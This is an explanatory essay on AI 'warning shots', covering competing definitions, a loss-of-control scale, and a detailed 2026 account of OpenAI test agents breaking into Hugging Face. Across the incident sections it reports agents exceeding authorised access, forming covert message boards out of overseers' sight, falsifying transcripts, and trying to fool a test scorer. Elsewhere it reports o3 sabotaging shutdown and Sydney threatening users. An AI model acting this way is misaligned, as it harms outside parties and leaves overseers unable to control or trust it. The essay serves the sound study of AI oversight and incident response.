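# Warning Shots in AI Development: What Counts as One, and Whether the Public Would Learn of Them

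## What a warning shot is, and which events might be one

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is an event involving an AI system that stops short of irreversible catastrophe but gives people reason to take a larger danger seriously. This danger is usually that humans will lose control of future systems, or that someone will use them to kill very large numbers of people. People in the field speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

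Many people are waiting for a warning shot before they make up their minds. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay in favour of immediately halting the development of more capable AI, attributes this partly to the gap between the harm AI does now and the harm it might do later. People disagree about whether waiting is sensible. Some writers expect AI to go wrong in visible, survivable ways first, and expect governments to respond. Others think the alarming event will come too late, or that people will explain it away. Sceptics regard the incidents already called warning shots as ordinary software failures. An event inside a company can also serve as a warning to outsiders only if they learn of it.

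The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model can work as an agent, carrying out a task by taking actions on a computer as well as answering in text. In red-teaming, testers try to find a model's dangerous abilities or behaviour before anyone else does, often running the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and known faults. Internal models, which a company uses or tests but has not released, can be stronger than anything on sale. Safety researchers worry most about misalignment, in which a model, even without malice, pursues ends or uses means that its developer or user did not intend.

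### Where the phrase comes from

A literal warning shot is fired by someone who means to warn. Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent now at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes it in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) as often a last-ditch effort before escalation. An AI warning shot doesn't have to be intentional; it can be something that goes wrong and that onlookers take as a warning.

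According to AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, the researcher Paul Christiano introduced the phrase to AI safety writing. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes developers training models by trial and error and keeping whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence for itself would score well too, because doing the job properly is a good way to gain influence. Training could therefore favour such systems without anyone noticing, and early on they would make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail visibly. For example, an automated company might take the money and run, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being switched off. People would understand the general pattern but struggle to say how large the risk was, and fixing it might be expensive. So, Christiano writes, there may be no response "until we have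 a clear warning shot".

But Christiano points out that the better people get at catching small failures, the fewer medium-sized ones they will see, so good maintenance can remove the warnings. The other half of the essay describes a catastrophe with no warning shot. Institutions drift towards goals that are easy to measure, human control gradually weakens, and there may never be a single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

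In March 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo asked on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, which "AI safety warning shot" scenarios were the most plausible. The EA Forum's reference entry on the term, *Warning shot*, still cites his question. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but takes over only North Korea before somebody stops it. Kokotajlo doubted that anything like this would happen. Answering his question required a definition of "warning shot", and people have argued about that definition since.

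### Warning signs, fire alarms and near misses

A warning sign is anything that raises concern about a danger, whether or not it did harm. The EA Forum entry gives an exceptionally persuasive book as a possible example, and notes that people often use "warning shot" and "fire alarm" as synonyms for "warning sign".

The fire alarm is the most interesting of these because it works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) bases the idea on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the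 time. Yudkowsky attributes this to everyone checking how the others reacted while trying to look calm. An alarm bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

For AI, Yudkowsky expects only smoke, which he thinks "is always going to be arguable". Grace (2021) describes the missing fire alarm as an event after which fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do) would be "socially acceptable instead of embarrassing". AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* uses the term slightly differently, to mean an event that signals AGI may be imminent, such as an AI doing something brilliant. The event typically involves no damage or misbehaviour.

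A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm and did not. Regulators face the practical question of whether near misses count. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) examines the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, and finds that both mostly require harm to have happened first. Yet a developer may see its model give someone help with a weapon and never learn what that person went on to do. The paper argues for acting before harm occurs when severe and irreversible harm is likely, the time to intervene is short, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. Public health already works this way. The World Health Organization's rules require even a single case of smallpox to be reported, because the disease itself is reason enough for a warning.

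### How high to set the bar

The EA Forum entry has the most demanding definition. It defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Nobody could tell whether an event had reduced existential risk until years afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to AGI, uses the term for a similar level of harm. It describes the warning shot people commonly predict as a "limited, sub-existential disaster", a Chernobyl for AGI.

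Kokotajlo defined a warning shot by its effect on opinion rather than the damage it caused. The event had to make a substantial share of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, more worried about existential risk. Kokotajlo later defined "substantial" as more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. Under a 2024 definition, a warning shot is convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterwards, and useful only if it comes before the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent the catastrophe even if it has not happened yet.

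One objection to such bars is that hardly anything clears them. Replying to Kokotajlo, one critic argued that COVID-19 would probably fail the 50% test as a warning about pandemics, and that perhaps no event would ever pass it for any existential risk. Another person could think of only one candidate, an asteroid that people had to divert from the Earth, and wasn't sure even about that. The critic's point about COVID-19 has since gained support. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that the pandemic caused 15 to 35 million excess deaths and finds that society has done surprisingly little to prepare for the next one. Kokotajlo conceded that smaller shots that convince perhaps 10% of sceptics were worth considering, and that a series of minor events might have the same effect as a single large one.

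AISafety.info describes a broad usage, in which a warning shot is any AI-caused event that inspires concern, and a narrow one that requires disastrous consequences such as mass death. An AI that tries to break out of its safeguards and is caught before doing harm meets only the broad definition. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also uses the term broadly, for major events that raise more alarm about AI. COVID-19 can count under this looser reading. AISafety.info suggests it as a possible warning shot for biological risk, and also gives the example of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which changed how Americans saw nuclear power.

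The definition of a warning shot affects what forecasts about them mean. If a warning shot is by definition something that changes minds, then "warning shots will be heeded" is automatically true, and "there will be no warning shots" could mean either that nothing bad will happen in time or that bad things will happen and nobody will care. Holly Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, quotes a comment by the writer Gwern, who objects that a warning shot is a conclusion people reach, not a thing they observe. It seems better to separate the event from the reaction, as *Warning shots for AI existential risk* does by calling a warning shot "successful" if it leads to effective action. An event can be good evidence without meeting any of that essay's criteria for success, which include coming early enough, making a strong impression, happening suddenly, surprising people, looking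 like AI's doing and turning people against further development.

### Sorting the candidates

Three questions distinguish most of the events that people have proposed as warning shots: whether the event did real harm, whether it happened in a test or in ordinary use, and whether the model, a user or an accident caused it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, similarly tags its entries by the entity responsible, the stage at which the event occurred and whether the outcome was intended.

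Many candidate warning shots come from tests and harmed nobody. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) collects several. In one, Palisade Research tested whether models would let themselves be shut down mid-task, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model caused the sabotage, but in a setting that people had built to see whether it would.

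Some events are caused by users. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a hacking campaign that Anthropic partly disrupted in 2025, in which someone had the company's model, Claude, carry out most of the operation on its own. The model was used in the real world and the harm was real, but a human intended it, so the case is a warning about misuse and provides little evidence about misalignment. In other cases, AI's role is unknown. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, investigators had not confirmed that the attackers used AI.

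Accidents are harder to classify because a human mistake and a model's choice can combine to cause them. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude got into the live systems of outside organisations during tests because someone had misconfigured the test environment. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

### Five levels of loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology has tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. It covers one danger only, loss of control, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define as a hypothetical state in which an AI system strays so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. Their method comes from intelligence work. Analysts first list indicators, the behaviours that would be worrying if they appeared, and then watch for indications,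 documented evidence that they have appeared. There are seven indicators:

- scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals behind an appearance of good behaviour
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access or data
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an unintended goal that works in training and goes wrong in new situations
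- drift, a gradual loss of alignment over successive deployments

The scale has a baseline and five levels above it.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or sporadic behaviour becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
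| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work, and harm occurs at scale |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most. Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology interview that the levels differ in whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3 but may start to lose that ability at Level 4.

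The levels leave much to judgement because their criteria are joined by semicolons and "and/or", which makes it unclear when meeting one is enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) rated three sets of incidents from that summer, all at Level 2. Yet its analysts matched one of them, an agent's attempt to deceive a software maintainer during a British government test, to three indicators. Read literally, three indicators in a single case is a mark of Level 4. Level 2 is the more sensible rating, since a human spotted the attempt and the testers reported no resulting harm, but it means the analysts relied on their overall impression rather than the table.

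*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival scheme that leaves less room for this. It grades scenarios by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A shutdown test in a laboratory would score very low on both, but it already counts as Level 1 on the institute's scale. Despite its loose wording, the institute's scale is more useful for deciding what counts as a warning, because it grades evidence that damage may be coming rather than the damage itself.

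### A boat race, a chatbot and a break-in

Three real events show how far the definitions diverge.

The oldest example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and learns to repeat whatever earns reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, but they had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of winning the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Clark and Amodei called this "harmless and amusing" in a game, but also a sign of a general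 problem, since people often cannot specify exactly what they want and so reward a rough proxy.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology and sometimes called itself Sydney, told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the confines of its search engine (Fortune, 2023). TIME reported that it told the philosophy professor Seth Lazar it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted the messages. It also claimed, without evidence, to have spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams. Microsoft said that long chats tended to derail the chatbot. The company capped the length of conversations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft places limits on Bing chatbot after alarming behavior* (2023). One commentary was titled *Bing's threats are a warning shot*.

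In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Test | Boat race | Sydney | Break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe that lowers later risk | No | No | No |
| Changes the minds of over half of sceptics | No | No | No sign of it |
| Makes over half of policymakers want to stop AI development | No | No | No sign of it |
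| Any AI-caused event that inspires concern | Yes, among researchers | Yes | Yes |
| Near miss | No | Doubtful | Yes, for a worse intrusion |
| Fire alarm | No | No | No |
| Level of loss of control | 0 or 1 | 2, at most | 2 |

The strict definitions reject all three events and the loosest accepts all three, so neither kind helps much to tell them apart. People disagree about the cases in between. In a forum debate that followed Kokotajlo's question, one participant counted the boat race as a minor warning shot because it had alerted researchers to a real problem. Another thought someone would have to die, or millions of dollars would have to be lost, because there would be plenty of evidence of danger and the hard part was getting people to take it seriously. A third remark in that debate, that having studied meltdowns in a laboratory is different from having Chernobyl to point to, seems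 to describe the difference correctly.

The catalogues also classify the boat race poorly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* files it under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, gives its stage as after deployment, and lists OpenAI as the party harmed. A machine assigned the first two labels, and the stage is wrong, because the agent only played a game in OpenAI's own experiments. The race doesn't fit the institute's indicators well either. The agent did exactly what its reward favoured, so this was not a case of a learned goal failing in a new situation, and Level 0 is as defensible as Level 1.

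If Sydney's threats count as manipulation, they were an isolated incident in real use, which puts them at Level 2, the same as the break-in. Few people would call the two equally serious. Sydney had no apparent means of carrying out a threat, whereas the agents at Hugging Face acted on someone else's real systems. A behaviour's level depends on where it occurred and how often, and only a little on what the system could do.

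Even the break-in has not worked as a fire alarm. Campaigners asked for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee requested a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, all of which are steps toward finding out more. The Institute for Security and Technology says analysts have tended either to be very alarmist about the summer's incidents or to play them down heavily, much like the uncertain reactions to smoke that Yudkowsky described. Part of the reason is that the incidents have no single clear cause, since people set up the conditions in which the agents acted. In all the cases the institute's analysts rated, testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet.

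## What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face in summer 2026

All sides in the debate argue over the break-in at Hugging Face, and their interpretations depend largely on who knew what and when. OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving about six weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public about the break-in, and OpenAI did so five days later. OpenAI took more than a month after that to reveal what its staff had seen.

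### The test

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that academic researchers published in May 2026, to measure how well its models could hack. Models have to turn known software flaws into working attacks but don't have to discover the flaws themselves, as the programmer Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access.

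OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally stop them from pursuing dangerous hacking, as its first public statement acknowledged (OpenAI, 2026). It also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviewers that it uses in its products, which probably mattered a lot. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post of August 26, reports that restoring ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software can make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test.

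Two models took part in the break-in. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available to the public. The other, an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the damage. In a technical report published alongside the blog post, OpenAI describes the internal model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things.

The agents' persistence was a problem in this test because some of the tasks may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than it allows its customers. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox.

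### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

On May 12, during training, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking other agents to supply it. OpenAI had given these agents no way to communicate, so the agent put the note in a shared internal system that existed for another purpose. Other agents found it and left their own notes, and the system became what OpenAI now calls a message board. An agent had left a stray file there as early as April 20, but the May 12 note is the first known message.

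By May 26, agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. In its August accounts, OpenAI didn't name the team or explain what it did with the information.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the shared system as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. This is the hardest of the missed signs to excuse, because the responders had correctly worked out what was happening two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It is also easy to overlook, because OpenAI describes the alert in the body of its technical report but leaves it out of both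 the report's table of key events and the blog post's timeline. Journalists found it anyway, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* led with it.

Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded and disabled the shared system. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the system. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and started a clean copy, which incidentally wiped the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Cybersecurity tests were running again by July 8, or by July 7 according to the technical report.

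The repair changed the software but not the models. OpenAI had trained the internal model while the first message board was in use, and it later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for communicating through improvised channels. On July 8, agents running on that model found another way to leave each other messages, and agents were back on the internet the same day.

### Inside Hugging Face

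The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and excluded its own response from the investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in the tests.

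On July 10 an agent obtained Hugging Face users' login credentials and shared them with the other agents. The next day agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access in several clusters of machines.

Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking a real company was not part of their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others refused to take part, and one declined on ethical grounds to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines but still used its stolen access. Of the roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

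OpenAI said in July that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test they were trying to pass. METR's investigators concluded that the agents went there mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and how to fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task without doing it, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

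METR's account of the motive seems better, because its investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. But each transcript was extremely long, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to read them. Agents had also tried to disguise what they were doing, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. OpenAI also found little sign that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers in addition to the automatic scorer.

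The agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems but did limited harm. They ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, collected many credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a few accounts at other companies. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. Such tampering would have been the most dangerous outcome because the damage could have spread to everyone who used them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, relays that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to the test. An attacker who wanted to do damage could presumably have done much more with the same access.

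### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of July 13, with the help of AI models that sort through its security data. It then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions using leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

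Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, stated that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company had reported the matter to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. The press knew no more four days later, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack but could not name a culprit.

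OpenAI didn't know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had touched any of OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, its agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. A security tool flagged unusual activity there just after noon (UTC) on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. During those hours, the agents became administrators of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool.

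Nothing tied this to Hugging Face until July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the story.

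OpenAI named itself the next day. In a paragraph of its first statement about the attack on Hugging Face, the company wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had actually discovered agents attacking OpenAI, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face, and needed Hugging Face's help to connect the two. A reader of the statement could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking another company.

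### Why nobody stopped the run earlier

OpenAI attributes the failure partly to poor communication between its teams. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board and did not understand what communication between agents meant. One team had seen the message board in use in late May, and the on-call staff who respond to security alerts had identified it on June 27.

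OpenAI's technical report suggests a reason. Agent behaviour of this kind did not fit neatly into the company's existing categories of safety incident and security incident, and understanding it could take several specialist teams. In July the responders found unauthorised accounts and a compromised system, so they repaired the system and locked the intruder out, as security staff normally do. That would have been a reasonable response to a human intruder, but this intruder was the agent being tested, and OpenAI restarted the test.

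OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which also suggests the existing rules were not clear enough. The company has been slightly inconsistent about how much blame to accept. Its blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says "could have". "Should" is the right word given what the responders knew on June 27.

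OpenAI also had a monitoring system that might have caught the agents, but it wasn't running on these tests. The system checks a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI was already using it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents. OpenAI says that if the current version had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

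This claim calls for caution for two reasons. First, it concerns the August version of the monitor. By then OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting exactly this behaviour, so the July version might have done worse. Second, an alert only helps if somebody acts on it. The people who received the June 27 alert understood its cause and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This change may matter more than the monitor.

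### When the public found out

OpenAI released its account in stages. Three days after the first statement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On August 5, two OpenAI researchers described the May message board and the July outage in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Companies usually put such details in a written report, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI gave the talk after the conference organisers approached the company. The full report followed on August 26, together with METR's. The public learned only then that staff had seen the message board in May and again in June.

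| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | First unauthorised message between agents | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | August 5 |
| About May 26 | A team sees the message board in use and forbidden internet access | That team | August 26 |
| June 27 | Responders trace an alert to the agents, and the run continues | On-call staff | August 26 |
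| July 4–5 | Outage and security incident | Security leaders, unaware of the message board | August 5 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days | July 16 |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI's alert, then the link to Hugging Face | Both companies | July 21 |

OpenAI disclosed the incident 70 days after the first message and published a full report after 106 days. For most of those 70 days it didn't know what its agents were doing, so the delay makes it look more secretive about the break-in itself than it was. It told the public within a day of linking the agents to Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the failure to notice as a main finding of the report and remarks that the next target could be a bank or a hospital.

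The early signs, however, did not become public until much later, about 92 days after the late-May sighting and 60 days after the June 27 alert. The investigation took up part of that time, and on July 21 OpenAI's leaders may not yet have known about either event. But for five weeks after the first disclosure, outsiders trying to judge the incident could not have known that OpenAI's staff had seen signs of it as it developed.

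OpenAI's description of the event also changed. In July the company called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and focused on what models could now do to computer systems. In the August blog post, it wrote, "We consider this incident a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". It said that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed, making loss-of-control incidents possible with today's models. By then it had also paused some of its training. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, has also called the incident a major warning shot.

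OpenAI's notice, which came five days after Hugging Face's, is harder to interpret. OpenAI came forward quickly, though no US law required it to. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, reported it to law enforcement and found OpenAI's server name in its evidence, so silence would have been risky. Another episode that summer had no corporate victim to raise the alarm. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as another message board, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it in September.

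## The view that warning shots will come and will be heeded

Some people had expected an event like the Hugging Face break-in for years, and found the prospect fairly reassuring. They predict that AI will go wrong in ways people can see and survive before it goes wrong in ways they can't, and that governments and companies will act on the early failures. Few of them are equally confident in both predictions. Some of the best arguments that warnings will come are from researchers who are pessimistic about the response. One of the clearest arguments that governments would respond is from a writer who doubts they will get a warning.

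### Why weaker systems should fail first

In a reply posted under *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (2020), a critic told Kokotajlo that his bar for a warning shot was too high and described a different future. In it, AI employees embezzle funds, AI assistants threaten and manipulate their users, AI soldiers desert, and the AIs try to cover up what they did. Such failures are rare, but occasionally one makes headlines, and most people come to recognize a serious problem. Plenty of people then work on it because they want AI to be useful.

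Kokotajlo had argued that only a narrow range of ability separates an AI too stupid to scare people from one too clever to fail at taking over. The critic asked whether he thought the same was true of humans. Many humans could frighten or kill a lot of people, but hardly any could take over a country.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives a reason to expect gradual progress. Developers constantly train models to do impressive things, and training weeds out models that hold back. This counts against the scenario Yudkowsky often describes, in which an AI conceals its abilities until it can win. So before any AI can build the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's stories, earlier ones will have done something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument that people will see dangerous abilities coming, but a weaker argument that they will see dangerous aims, since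 a model can do impressive work while hiding its aims.

The safety researcher Rohin Shah has defended the gradual view at length and invented an example of the kind of warning he expects. In his example, a company adapts a language model to take orders and payments in restaurants. Someone discovers that the model gives a free meal to customers who tell it about a painful breakup. The company assumes the model will learn to stop losing money, but two days later the trick still works and the losses have reached millions of dollars. Months later, engineers find that the model had learned to value tips 100 times as much as the price of the food, and customers who tricked it tipped well out of guilt. The failure kills no one and gives safety researchers a costly example of a model pursuing the wrong goal.

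Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, expected no such warning for deception. He thought advanced AIs would be much alike, so if the first one were deceptive, the rest would be too. They could wait and turn on humanity at once, leaving no chance to recover. Shah replied that this would require AI systems' collective abilities to jump suddenly from barely managing any deception to carrying out a coordinated takeover. Without such a jump, AIs should go through a period of trying to deceive people and getting caught. An AI about to be replaced might also try a plan it knows will probably fail, or a human might convincingly demonstrate that a model is deceptive. Hubinger's point about similarity does little to rule these out.

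Kokotajlo objected that no sudden jump in ability is necessary. AIs might become good at deceiving people, and at judging their own chances, before they become good at taking over. Sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so they can surprise the captain without any sudden change in their abilities. Shah accepted that the first takeover attempt might therefore succeed, but didn't think this mattered much for predicting warnings. Humans deceive one another over smaller things long before they could take over the world, and Shah saw no reason for AIs to be different.

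Shah then gave numerical estimates for several kinds of warning. He assumed that abilities would grow without jumps and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AIs capable of such damage were doing a significant amount of work.

| Kind of event | Shah's example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
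| Comparable to something the law punishes | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI blows up a building after hiding its plan from everyone | 60% |
| Failed attempt to take over the world | None given; attempts stopped only by other AIs don't count | 20% |

Shah seems right about small deceptions and Kokotajlo about takeovers. But people would presumably fix the failures they can see. The critic who predicted embezzling AIs thought this could leave only the patient, treacherous AIs. Everything would then depend, in the critic's view, on how willing people were to generalise from the failures they had fixed.

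*Preparing for a warning shot* (2026) gives further reasons to expect warning shots, based largely on how developers now build AI. They retrain and replace models often, so a model that expects to lose its values or its place has a reason to act early, even if clumsily. Models' abilities are also uneven, so a model might be very good at one part of a plan, poor at another, and wrong about which is which. Progress could also stall, leaving more time for things to go wrong before the most dangerous systems exist. The essay claims only that the chance of a high-profile warning is non-trivial. The agents at Hugging Face had uneven abilities of this kind. They were skilled enough to break into a company's servers, but they did it to get around a check that did not exist.

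### Why governments might respond

lc, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, made the political argument in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022). The post answers people who expect governments to learn as little from an AI disaster as they did from COVID-19. lc thinks Three Mile Island is the better comparison. That accident didn't conclusively kill anyone, yet the regulation that followed made new American reactors uneconomic. A pandemic looks like a natural event, whereas a meltdown gives the public an industry to blame. An AI disaster would offer a large technology company.

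lc doesn't promise a wise response. The post compares it to the one after the September 11 attacks, with a war in the wrong country as well as new security agencies. It also doubts that governments will get the opportunity, because a misaligned AI able to cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 could probably kill everyone.

One reply to the post identifies a serious problem for the whole view. Its writer agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation, but thought that a small one wouldn't, and that weaker AIs were more likely to cause small ones. If so, the gradual-progress argument is mostly a reason to expect small events, while the political argument seems to depend on a big one. Three Mile Island is a partial answer, because it suggests that having someone to blame can matter more than the number of deaths. By that standard, the break-in was a promising candidate, since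 OpenAI named itself.

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives another reason a modest event might be enough. Politicians find it hard to justify acting against an abstract future risk, but after an incident, campaigners can ask them to respond to something that has already happened. Four days after OpenAI's first statement, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the break-in had thrown open the Overton window, the range of policies that people will seriously consider. One reader replied that it was the first AI development their mother had heard of. But Leong warned that the window might not stay open, as it hadn't after the launch of ChatGPT.

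Some evidence suggests that even a disaster would change sceptics' minds only slightly. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* (2024) cites a study which found that sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. This is a problem for anyone who defines a warning shot by how many sceptics it converts. It weakens lc's argument less, because a legislator needn't believe in human extinction to want to regulate a company whose product killed 100,000 people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* raises a different doubt, that companies will keep racing unless the disaster leads to rules that change what they stand to gain.

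### What an event needs in order to work

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues against waiting for a warning shot, but its conditions for a successful warning are useful to people who expect one. One condition is that the event surprises people, since they rarely rethink their beliefs when something they expected happens. A series of gradually worsening cyberattacks could therefore achieve less than a single shocking one, because people would get used to each in turn.

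People also have to see AI as the cause. They might not do so after a pandemic, however many people it killed. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI's help might carry no sign of that help.

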